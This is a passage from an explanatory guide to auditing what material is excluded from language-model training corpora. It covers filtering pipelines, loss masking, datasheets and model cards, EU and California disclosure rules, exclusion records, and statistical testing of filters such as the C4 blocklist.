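# Auditing what a language model was never shown in pretraining

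## How material comes to be missing from a model's training

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, called the corpus, and what it can tell a user about chemistry or Welsh grammar comes largely from that collection. Developers delete some material from the corpus on purpose, crude filters remove a good deal more, and much never reaches the developers at all. An exclusion is any material that the corpus lacks, for whatever reason. Auditing exclusions means finding out what is missing, how it came to be missing, and how the gap affects the finished model. This work matters most when a developer presents a gap as a safeguard, reasoning that a model cannot explain how to make a nerve agent if its corpus contained no instructions for making one.

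### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage. Software splits the corpus into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

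Midtraining, which some papers call annealing, continues the same prediction task on a smaller and more specialised set of texts. Beam's midtraining used about 950 billion tokens. In the first and larger part, nine-tenths of the material was new, much of it technical writing that other language models had rewritten as tutorials and worked problems. An auditor has to check the midtraining data too, because a subject that the developer filtered out of pretraining can return in a textbook chosen for midtraining.

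After pretraining, the model only continues text. Post-training makes it an assistant by training it to imitate example conversations, then rewarding it for good attempts at tasks. Most models learn to refuse requests at this stage.

### One web page on its way into the corpus

Suppose a pharmacist publishes an English-language page on how the death cap mushroom destroys the liver. The page quotes two sentences from a French handbook and ends with a practice question for students.

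A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, must reach a web page before that page can enter the training data. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Reflection combined part of it with pages from other providers, for a total of 245 billion pages. A parser then reduces each page to plain text, and a poor parser loses formulas and code before any filter has run.

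Next, a small classifier scores the page for English. In FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, a page needs a score of at least 0.65 to pass, and about 40% of the documents extracted from Common Crawl do, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). The pharmacist's page passes, including its French sentences, because the classifier scores whole pages.

Quality scoring starts with simple rules. One of them, which *AboutMe* (2024) reproduces from DeepMind's Gopher model, requires at least two words from a list of eight such as "the", "of" and "with". Such rules suit ordinary prose, but when Reflection applied them at their usual settings to the mathematics, code and science pages it had kept by other means, they would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens. The next step is a classifier that imitates the judgement of a larger language model, and it may reject the mushroom page. Reflection tested several classifiers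 on pages chosen to mislead them, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. The popular FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and Reflection's own scored 0.91. The test set is small and mixes several kinds of misleading page, but the result suggests that a quality filter can act as an undeclared topic filter.

Developers also remove duplicates, some as their first step. Exact copies made up more than half of Reflection's crawl, and removing them left 97 billion pages. Developers find near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of tokens. They normally keep one copy, so little knowledge should be lost at this step, though Reflection accepts that some distinct pages will be mistaken for copies.

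The practice question is more likely to get the page removed. Developers test models on published question sets, and a model trained on the answers scores too well. They therefore search the corpus for those questions, a step known as decontamination. Reflection deletes any document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. If the pharmacist took the question from a medical exam that is also a benchmark, the whole page is deleted.

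Safety filtering may also remove material. FineWeb's developers start by blocking adult sites by web address. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes an English and Chinese model, reports using a language model to look for "policy-prohibited data". Whether that includes an article on a poison depends on the policy.

A page that passes all these steps may still be left out of training, because the developer still has to choose the final mix. Reflection sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers by classifier score, dropped the bottom eleven, and repeated the best of the other nine up to about twice in the mix. The open project Marin sorts documents into 200 buckets by topic and quality. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to draw from each bucket. If a bucket's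 weight is near zero, almost none of its documents are used in training, even though they are still on disk.

Removing near-copies cut Beam's general English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion. The rules then cut it to 14.9 trillion and the classifier to 6.7 trillion, about one-fifteenth of the original. A page that would fail more than one filter is counted only under the first that removes it, so these figures do not show how much each filter would remove alone.

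### Gaps that begin before the pipeline, and gaps it makes

Some material is missing because it never reaches the training pipeline. Crafts that people teach by hand leave no text, and a crawler can't collect text on paper until somebody scans it. Every document used to train talkie, a model that learned from English text written before 1931, had to come from a physical source. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human transcriptions of the same texts, so a book can be in the corpus and still be partly missing. Platforms can also delete text before a crawler reaches it, as Chinese platforms do with posts about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

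Site owners also shut crawlers out, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters and Time now block AI crawlers by default and admit only those on an approved list. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), as cited in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. The study explicitly does not support the inference that models are trained on more misinformation than news, because its researchers could not see inside any company's training set. A robots.txt file records the site owner's wishes, but a crawler may have ignored it, or the developer may have a licence or an older copy of the pages.

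Every corpus also has a cutoff date. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on pages linked up to December 2017, so its training data did not include the questions in CoQA, a reading test released later. But in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that the corpus did include about 15% of the test's news passages, since those articles were older than the questions written about them.

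Language filters create some of the largest gaps that developers make themselves. A model trained on FineWeb alone lacks the 60% of documents that fell below the English threshold. Developers also sometimes remove material deliberately for reasons other than safety. Radford and colleagues removed every Wikipedia page from GPT-2's corpus because many other datasets draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made their test results harder to interpret.

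### Text the model reads but does not learn to predict

Loss masking excludes material only partly, by keeping it in the training text without training the model to predict it. In ordinary training, each token xᵢ adds a loss of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). The less probable the model rated the token given the preceding text, the larger the loss and the more strongly training adjusts the weights. Under loss masking, the developer sets this loss to zero for chosen tokens, but the model still uses them to predict what follows. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes this for dangerous passages, so that a model can recognise and respond to them without being trained to write them.

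Loss masking leaves unwanted tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compare it with a stricter method that also replaces each unwanted token with a blank marker. Loss masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but they point out that the model may still form an internal representation of words it only reads. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses this effect by including an invented token throughout midtraining with its loss masked, so that the model learns to react to the token without learning to produce it. A masked passage is therefore still in the corpus, and a developer's claim that a model "was not trained on" it is ambiguous.

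The share of masked tokens is also not a sufficient measure. According to *Surprise Masking* (2026), two masks that cover equal shares of the private data in a corpus can still differ in how much an attacker can extract if one of them exposes every copy of some private value, such as a phone number.

### Absent text, absent knowledge, absent behaviour

Three statements are easy to confuse: that a text is absent from the corpus, that the knowledge is absent from the model, and that the behaviour is absent from its output. GPT-2 is the classic case in which only one of the first two is true.

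Radford and colleagues deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's corpus, but the model could still translate a little French. After a few example pairs in the prompt, it scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 in the other direction on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. Both scores are poor, and the higher one owes much to GPT-2's fluent English. The best system of the day that had learned without paired translations reached 33.5. GPT-2's scores still surprised the researchers, who ran a language detector over the corpus and found about 10 MB of French in 40 GB of text. The French appeared inside English pages, often beside its translation, as in a line where a speaker prefers "parfum" to "perfume".

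In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish, with and without the roughly 2% of documents that mix two languages. Without those documents, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the ones with side-by-side translations, about 0.3% of the corpus, raised it to 20.2. That small share therefore restored most of the lost ability, and some ability remained even without the whole 2%. Unlike GPT-2, these models were trained on some 60 billion tokens of the second language, so the experiment tests how models link languages, not how they learn one from fragments.

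Talkie also picked up material its developers had tried to filter out of the corpus, which was meant to contain nothing later than 1930. An early version could discuss Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the full model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering, and give wrong catalogue dates and modern introductions to old books as typical causes. They also used present-day Claude models to grade and converse with talkie in post-training, which was another way for modern information to enter the model.

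A model can also be trained on a text without learning the facts in it. The smallest version of GPT-2 correctly answered no more than 1% of a set of factual questions and the largest 4.1%, though both were trained on the same pages. A model's behaviour also does not always show what it knows. GPT-2's news summaries became much worse when the researchers left out the cue "TL;DR:", although the model itself had not changed. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure describes Beam's replies and does not show what it knows.

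### What each level of access can support

Which of the three statements an auditor can test depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | Text absent from the corpus | Knowledge absent from the model | Behaviour absent from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | On the developer's word | On the developer's word | On the developer's word |
| Filter and corpus | Yes, within the error of the search | A prediction, still to be tested | No |
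| Weights | Indirect evidence only | Yes, within the reach of the tests | Yes, for the prompts tried |
| Chat only | Very weak evidence | Weak evidence, since refusal can look like ignorance | Yes, for the prompts tried |

The rows are not ranked. Beam's weights are public, so anyone can measure how probable the model finds a given passage, or train it further to see whether knowledge surfaces, but its parser and quality classifiers are Reflection's own. Marin's source list and processing code are open, so an auditor can start from the training data instead, but a rebuilt corpus may still differ from the one the model read. Held explains that Marin downloads each dataset from its original publisher, and one of them, a code dataset called the Stack v3, removes files as their owners opt out. It is better for an auditor to ask for a frozen copy of the corpus. Reflection made one before Beam's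 pretraining and labelled every stretch of tokens by source document.

### The form of a checkable claim

A checkable claim of exclusion includes what material was excluded, at what stage, by what method, and an estimate of what remains. For GPT-2, the claim would be that the developers removed non-English web pages before pretraining by filtering whole pages, and that about 10 MB of French remained.

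Few safety claims include that much detail. The safety section of Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data but gives no threshold, error rate or amount removed. Reflection evidently knows how to measure a filter, since elsewhere the report gives 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall for the detector that discards blank scanned pages.

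Accounts of what was removed from a model's training data can easily omit the stage of training involved. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, concentrated their search for test questions on midtraining and the long-context stage after it, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. A statement that they removed test questions from the training data, without naming the stages, would mislead readers who took it to include pretraining.

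A random sample is often enough to check the remainder. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) needed single-language corpora, so it ran a language classifier over 5,000 lines from each and estimated that a 1,000 MB corpus contained roughly 1 MB of stray English. But a sample of that size can miss small amounts. If 5,000 random lines contain no French, the true share could still be about 0.06% (the usual 95% bound, three divided by the sample size), even if the classifier makes no errors. In a corpus as large as GPT-2's, that is 24 MB, more than twice the amount from which GPT-2 learned its French.

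## Reading and writing the record of what was left out

An auditor usually begins with whatever the developer has published about its data and its model. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several standard forms for these documents, and the best known are datasheets, data statements and model cards. Their designers mainly wanted to help people choose a suitable dataset or model, so most of the fields describe material that is present and only a few concern what was excluded.

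### Three standard forms

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the datasheet from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Two of its sixteen questions about a dataset's composition concern what is missing. The first is whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if the sample is unrepresentative, why. The second is "Is any information missing from individual instances?", where an instance is a single document or record. A note beneath the second question rules out using it to report deliberate exclusions: "This does not include intentionally removed information".

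Developers should report deliberate removal in the datasheet's preprocessing section, where "removal of instances" is one of six examples of work to describe. The form's most useful questions for an auditor are two follow-ups in that section, on whether the developer saved the raw data and whether the cleaning software is available. Anyone with both can rerun the cleaning and see what it removes. The form has no question about how much the developer removed or how often the filter was wrong. Gebru and colleagues also tell developers to omit questions that don't apply, so a blank may mean that the developer removed nothing or that nobody answered. They state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

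*The German Commons* (2025), which describes 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, includes a completed datasheet. The preprocessing answer lists six steps, among them filtering by language, removing badly scanned text and removing personal information, but not how much text each step took out. The raw data is not supplied, on the grounds that the source datasets are still public. According to the same answer, the open software ensures "complete reproducibility", but this is true only as long as the original publishers don't change or remove their datasets.

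Data statements come from linguistics. Bender and Friedman proposed them in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) so that readers would know whose language a dataset represents. Several of the nine fields describe the speakers, the annotators and the setting. The field on selection begins "Which texts were included" and has no matching question about the texts left out.

The current version is much better on this point. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set it out in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, where they ask anyone who selects from a larger collection to list the "topics, keywords, or other filters used" and the reason for each. Technical details, such as the exact search terms, go in a separate field. They also want developers to state when something is unknown. But for a corpus assembled from other people's datasets,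 they ask for documentation of the immediate sources only. If dataset C comes from B, and B from A, a filter applied in making A need not appear in C's statement, and the reader has to follow the links back to find it.

Model cards contain the least about exclusions. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) designed a one- or two-page summary of how well a model performs for different groups of people. One of its nine sections covers training data, but they say this "may not be possible to provide in practice". They also say that companies need not reveal proprietary training techniques, so a developer could fill in a model card properly without mentioning any filters.

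### How much developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched 55 technical reports on language models and their datasets for accounts of how developers had removed harmful text. The developers of the earliest models, such as BERT, trained on sources like Wikipedia and did not consider the problem. A later group of developers documented their filters and sometimes released the results. The C4 corpus, for example, was released in both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone can compare them to see what the filter removed. More recent developers tend to use the format of datasheets and model cards but describe their filtering only in general terms. For example, Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

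Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of such filtering for ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. But OpenAI states in its GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's risks and safety tests, that it used classifiers and word lists to reduce erotic text in the pretraining data. An auditor should therefore search everything a developer has published on a model before recording that it disclosed nothing. The survey covers models only up to about the end of 2024.

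Filtering for dangerous knowledge is no better documented. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text filtered to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They also found that labs that mentioned safety filtering did not specify what they had removed, how much, how they had removed it, or how they had checked the filtering.

The 2026 reports on Beam and JoyAI-LLM Flash are just as vague about safety filtering, though Beam's includes detailed figures for its quality filters. Developers probably publish more about quality filters because those filters raise test scores, whereas publishing figures for safety filters mostly gives critics something to dispute.

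### The EU template and California's AB 2013

Two laws now oblige developers to publish information about training data, and neither requires a list of exclusions.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Most of the template covers sources: public datasets, licensed data, and the web domains from which the provider scraped the most text. One field covers the measures a provider took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, and a general description is enough. Virology papers are legal, so a provider that removed all of them from its corpus would not have to mention it there. The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act gave providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market, and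 it allowed the Commission to enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, a few days after xAI sued to block it. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. One of the summary's twelve items is whether the developer did any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data, and for what purpose. This item comes closer to requiring disclosure of exclusions than the EU field does, because it is not limited to illegal content. But a developer could arguably satisfy it with one sentence saying that it removed low-quality and unsafe text to improve the model. An auditor can use either document to establish where a corpus came from, but must ask the developer directly what it took out.

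### Reading Marin's figures

Marin, the open project whose sampling method the previous section described, publishes much more than these laws require. According to Held, its Datakit pipeline began with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents and 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8.4% of the tokens. Datakit then searched for test questions using exact 13-word matches and deleted every document it flagged, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05%.

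These figures are good by the standards of the field, but they leave an auditor with many questions. The larger figure is for deleted duplicates, which made up 12.5% of the documents but only 8.4% of the tokens, so they were shorter than average, at roughly 910 tokens against 1,350. They may have been boilerplate pages, or short news items that many sites had copied. If Datakit kept one copy of each, the main effect was that the model saw those facts less often. The total does not show how alike two documents had to be before one of them was deleted.

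At about four characters to a token, the 0.05% is some 55 GB of text, more than GPT-2's entire corpus. Whether that loss matters depends on which subjects the tests cover. If several covered medicine, the losses would cluster in medical teaching material. Marin sorts its documents into 40 topics only after these two steps, so the topic counts describe only the documents that remained.

Most of the 25.25 trillion tokens in the starting total came from datasets that a few organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, had built from public crawls. Datakit's counts exclude anything those organisations had already filtered out. If one of them had deleted every page about nerve agents, Marin's percentages would be the same. Marin also accepts only datasets with permissive licences or explicit permission for model training, and no total exists for the text excluded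 under this rule.

The figures also don't cover how much of the remaining text was used in training. About 23.1 trillion tokens remained after both steps. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's 535B model finished pretraining on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, with changes to the data mix during the run. If the run used the Datakit corpus, which seems likely, and tokens were counted in the same way, at least 5 trillion tokens that passed every filter were never used to train the model. The true amount would be higher, because Marin repeats its best documents.

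An auditor can close some of these gaps by rerunning Marin's public code and saving the documents it deletes. Marin ties each dataset to a fixed version where possible, which helps, but files that publishers have since taken down are still unavailable.

### A record for one exclusion

The stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' two main filters also removed about 8.4% of its pretraining documents, but it removed those containing words associated with dangerous biology, while the share removed in Marin's case was duplicate text. The amount removed is hard to interpret without the other facts about the filter, which an exclusion record puts in one place.

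| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Target | The material the developer meant to remove, with examples from both sides of the boundary |
| Reason | Safety, law, privacy, copyright, quality, or keeping test questions out |
| Stage | Where the filter ran (pretraining, midtraining or post-training) and any stage it did not cover |
| Method and version | Word list, classifier or human review, with the exact release of any software or model |
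| Threshold | The score or word count that triggers removal, and whether the whole document goes |
| Amount removed | Documents and tokens, with the totals before the step |
| Measured error | Precision and recall, with the size and origin of the sample behind them |
| Replacement text | New text that filled the space, or how often the remaining text was repeated |
| Known leaks | Target material found afterwards, and an estimate of what remains |
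| Access to the removed set | Who holds it, for how long, and who may inspect it on what terms |

The developer should complete one record for each filter at each stage and one for each dataset it inherited from someone else. Many entries for inherited datasets will be "not known", but these are still worth recording.

O'Brien and colleagues' paper supplies most of the record's entries for their stricter filter. They targeted text related to a public set of exam-style questions on hazardous biology, which they used as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge. The filter removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. It was a blocklist, which they made by having the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents.

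The paper is less clear about the threshold. It mostly describes the filter as catching documents with two or more listed terms, but one sentence implies that it took more than two, so it is unclear whether a page with exactly two would be deleted. The public code should settle this, which is a good reason to link to it in the record next to the description.

Naming the method matters because "we filtered for toxicity" can accurately describe filters that behave very differently. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several harm filters over the same web pages, one word list removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women, while the Perspective classifier removed 0.13%.

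Without the replacement field, nobody can tell whether a change in the model came from the missing text or from whatever took its place. O'Brien and colleagues kept the total at 550 billion tokens by letting training run slightly past one full pass through the filtered data. When they used a milder filter in midtraining, they replaced the removed text with documents that the blocklist had flagged and a classifier had then cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. If they had used general web pages instead, the model might have become worse at biology simply because it was trained on less science.

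The entry for known leaks is the most likely to change after release. Radford and colleagues found French in GPT-2's corpus only because the model's translations surprised them. The record therefore needs a version number, a date, and someone responsible for updating it.

When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped in one section. The researchers therefore spread those questions across the stages of making a dataset and, on lawyers' advice, replaced questions about legal compliance with questions of fact. Teams would probably also avoid an exclusion record if it arrived as a separate safety form at the end of a project. It is better for engineers to complete it when they run the filter, while they still remember why they chose the threshold. As a further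 check, McMillan-Major and Bender suggest that someone from outside the project interview a team member, treating each field as a question.

### Whether to publish the removed text

The last field in the record is the most contentious. The removed text is the best evidence of what a filter removed, but a safety filter collects exactly the material that the developer wanted to keep from misusers, and publishing it would save them the work of searching. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their removed text as a precaution, even though they had worked only with the stand-in material.

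Their reasoning strengthens the case for withholding the removed set. They argue that someone trying to train the missing knowledge back into a filtered model might have more trouble finding good text than computing power. They cite a reported cost of more than $200,000 for creating the biology documents and questions they used, along with related sets. Publishing the removed set could provide much of the needed text for free.

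The removed set is more dangerous when the filter is more precise. In midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents, and their classifier cleared nearly half of those. The set removed by the blocklist therefore contains a lot of ordinary biology, which anyone hoping to misuse the set would have to sort through. A more accurate filter leaves a smaller and more concentrated collection, so the developers with the best filters have the strongest reason to keep the results private.

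Keeping the removed set secret also achieves less when the corpus is public. O'Brien and colleagues filtered an open dataset and released their code, so a capable group could probably rebuild the removed set. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end GPUs, and the blocklist alone needs only ordinary processors. If a company's corpus is private, withholding the removed set offers real protection, but outsiders then cannot check the company's claims.

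Auditors can check a filter without the developer publishing everything it removed. One way is sealed access, in which named auditors read the removed set on the developer's systems or under an agreement that forbids copying. A milder version already exists for the 24,453 biology documents behind the blocklist, which their creators share with registered researchers. Sealed access gives an auditor the most information, because they can search for subjects the developer never thought to mention. But it takes time and security vetting, and the public has to trust the auditor's account.

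A random sample exposes much less. Reading 400 removed documents is enough to estimate the share removed by mistake to within about five percentage points. The auditor has to choose the documents, since a developer could otherwise pick flattering ones. For example, the developer can number all the removed documents and give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry. The auditor then picks numbers at random. This prevents the developer from swapping documents afterwards, but not from leaving some off the list at the start.

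Summary counts are the least risky to release, and developers could publish them in nearly every case. A table of removed documents by subject, language, source and year could show, for instance, that a filter for weapons chemistry had also removed a third of the pages on pesticide poisoning. But the subject labels usually come from another classifier, which also makes mistakes, and readers cannot check the counts without seeing some of the documents. Developers could reasonably publish the counts and the full record, let an independent auditor draw a sample, and reserve sealed access for filters that a safety claim depends on.

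## Testing the filter itself

An auditor who can run a filter can measure its errors without relying on the developer's figures. This requires checking the removed text for documents that should have been kept and the retained text for documents that should have been removed. Most published audits concentrate on the removed text, which is easier to check. The retained text is usually many times larger, and a few missed documents in it can defeat the filter's purpose.

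### The procedure

The auditor first obtains the filter's exact word list or classifier, along with its threshold and matching rules. If the developer refuses to share these, the auditor can try to rebuild the filter from the published description. Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt one common kind of quality filter by training a small classifier to tell 50,000 good documents from 50,000 random web pages. The filter removed 15.1% of the mentions of Western men in their test pages when the good documents came from Wikipedia, and 44.6% when they came from pages that Reddit users had recommended. A rebuilt filter can therefore behave very differently from the original unless the developer has described the training data as well as the method.

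The auditor then runs the filter on a random sample of the text that reached it in the real pipeline. The finished corpus is unsuitable because the filter has already removed most of its targets. Raw crawled pages can also mislead if other filters ran earlier, because those filters will have removed some of the pages this one targets.

Next, before anyone reads a document, the auditor defines what counts as target material, starting from the target entry in the exclusion record if the developer has filled one in. At least two people then label a mixture of removed and retained documents by hand, without knowing which ones the filter removed.

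The auditor uses the labels to estimate precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed documents that the developer meant to remove, so a sample of removed documents is enough to estimate it. Recall is the share of all target documents that the filter removed, so the auditor also needs a sample of the documents the filter kept to estimate how many targets it missed.

Finally, the auditor breaks the removals down by topic, dialect and group of people, because overall figures can hide large losses in any one of these. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of the documents, a filter that removes 5% of all documents could delete half of those in that dialect, and they would still be only one in a hundred of the documents removed. The useful figure is the share of each group's documents that the filter removed from the original sample.

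### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose a billion documents reach a filter and a million of them contain target material. If the filter has 98% recall, it misses 20,000 of those. At 5 KB of text each, the missed documents total 100 MB, ten times the amount of French text from which GPT-2 learned to translate a little.

The auditor doesn't know these numbers in advance. Suppose the filter removed ten million documents. The auditor labels 400 of them and finds 40 targets, which suggests that the filter's precision is 10% and that it removed about a million targets. The auditor then labels 10,000 retained documents and finds no targets.

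If a share p of the retained documents are targets, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if an auditor finds no targets in n documents, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 10,000 documents the bound is 0.03%, which allows about 300,000 targets in a billion retained documents. If the filter removed 1,000,000 targets, its recall could then be as low as 1,000,000 ÷ 1,300,000, or 77%. To show with the same confidence that no more than 20,000 targets remained, the auditor would have to read about 150,000 retained documents without finding one.

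Few auditors can read that much. It is quicker to look for misses among documents that scored just below the threshold or that a second detector flags. Any target found this way proves that the filter misses some. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the filter works, because the second detector may overlook the same kinds of document. Only the random sample gives an upper limit on the total number of misses.

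Rare targets also lower precision. In this example nine out of ten removals were mistakes, although the filter kept more than 99% of the harmless documents. On a test set with equal numbers of target and harmless documents, the same filter would have a precision of about 99%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the developer also gives the share of targets in the test set.

### The C4 blocklist

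The best-known filter audit concerns C4, a web corpus made from a 2019 crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the step that deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, comparing versions of the corpus made with and without it. The list's creators originally wanted to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

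The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but about 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule that deletes whole documents removes a disproportionate number of long ones.

Dodge and colleagues used software to group 100,000 randomly chosen removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. The researchers read 50 randomly chosen removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.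 With so few pages, the true figure for "gay" pages could easily be 25% or 45%.

A statistical model trained on tweets assigned each document to its most likely variety of English. By this measure, the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English.

The 42% depends heavily on the tweet model. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers to read C4 texts that the same model labelled as African American. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the model labelled with least confidence, but in only 23% of those it labelled with most confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. So the 42% is partly a removal rate for pages about hip hop. However, every grammatical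 construction that a separate classifier looks for, such as "He be driving", also became rarer after the blocklist was applied. The bias is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters and found that 13 favoured white mainstream English over African American text. But they chose the test pages by taking those the tweet model had labelled with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the native speakers had agreed with the model least in that range. An auditor would do better to use text of known origin, such as transcribed interviews, from speakers of both dialects.

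Even a simple word-list filter can let through words it is meant to block. The Washington Post found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, although the word is on the filter's list. The developers may have used a different version of the list, or the matching software may have missed some forms of the word. In either case, an auditor would find the problem only by searching the filter's output.

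### A classifier that removed more women than men

A trained classifier can skew a dataset as badly as a word list. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images from its image generator's training data. The filter removed about 5% of the images, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of these did not break its content policy, so the filter's precision was below 50%.

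OpenAI measured the filter's side effects by counting words in the image captions before and after filtering, which took a few minutes for hundreds of millions of images. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. A model trained on the filtered data responded to the prompt "a ceo" almost entirely with pictures of men, whereas one trained on the unfiltered data produced some pictures of women.

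OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifier may also have misjudged harmless pictures of women more often. Caption counts can't separate these explanations. An auditor could do so by identifying harmless pictures of men and women by hand and comparing the share of each that the filter removed.

OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If this classifier gave an 80% chance of "unfiltered", images of that kind were four times as common before filtering as after, so the image received a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. Reweighting repairs the proportions by making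 the model learn more from the remaining pictures of women, but it can't restore the variety of the deleted ones.

OpenAI's method for finding images that its classifier missed is also useful to auditors. The team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of its labelled data and noted which violent or sexual images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label them. The same method works on text if auditors search for documents that resemble the filter's known mistakes.

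### Seven filters on the same pages

OpenAI tested only its own filter, so its results can't show how much the choice of filter matters. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same material: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and the two quality filters described above. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 crawl. Software found the names of people on each page and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people with recorded gender and origin, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample.

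The C4 blocklist, also called the Shutterstock list, removed 4.2% of sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. It removed 3% of sentences mentioning women from formerly colonised countries or minorities, and 1.6% of those mentioning men from these groups. Some other filters had much smaller differences. The Perspective classifier's removal rates for the four groups were within 0.02 percentage points of each other, so these rates provide little evidence of bias.

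The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. Another widely used classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged. The Shutterstock list most often matched sexual words. A second list, HateBase, mostly matched terms connected with race and gender, but its five most common matches included "married to" and "of white", which appear in many harmless sentences. An auditor can find such entries in minutes by sorting the matches by frequency.

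Quality filters were a poor substitute for toxicity filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the one trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of the sentences flagged by the word lists and toxicity classifiers. The one trained on pages from Reddit links removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of the flagged ones.

Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so the benchmark does not measure precision or recall. If web text about women is more often pornographic, even an accurate filter would remove more of it. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The benchmark also covers only people well known enough to be in the database.

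### What a flag rate is a share of

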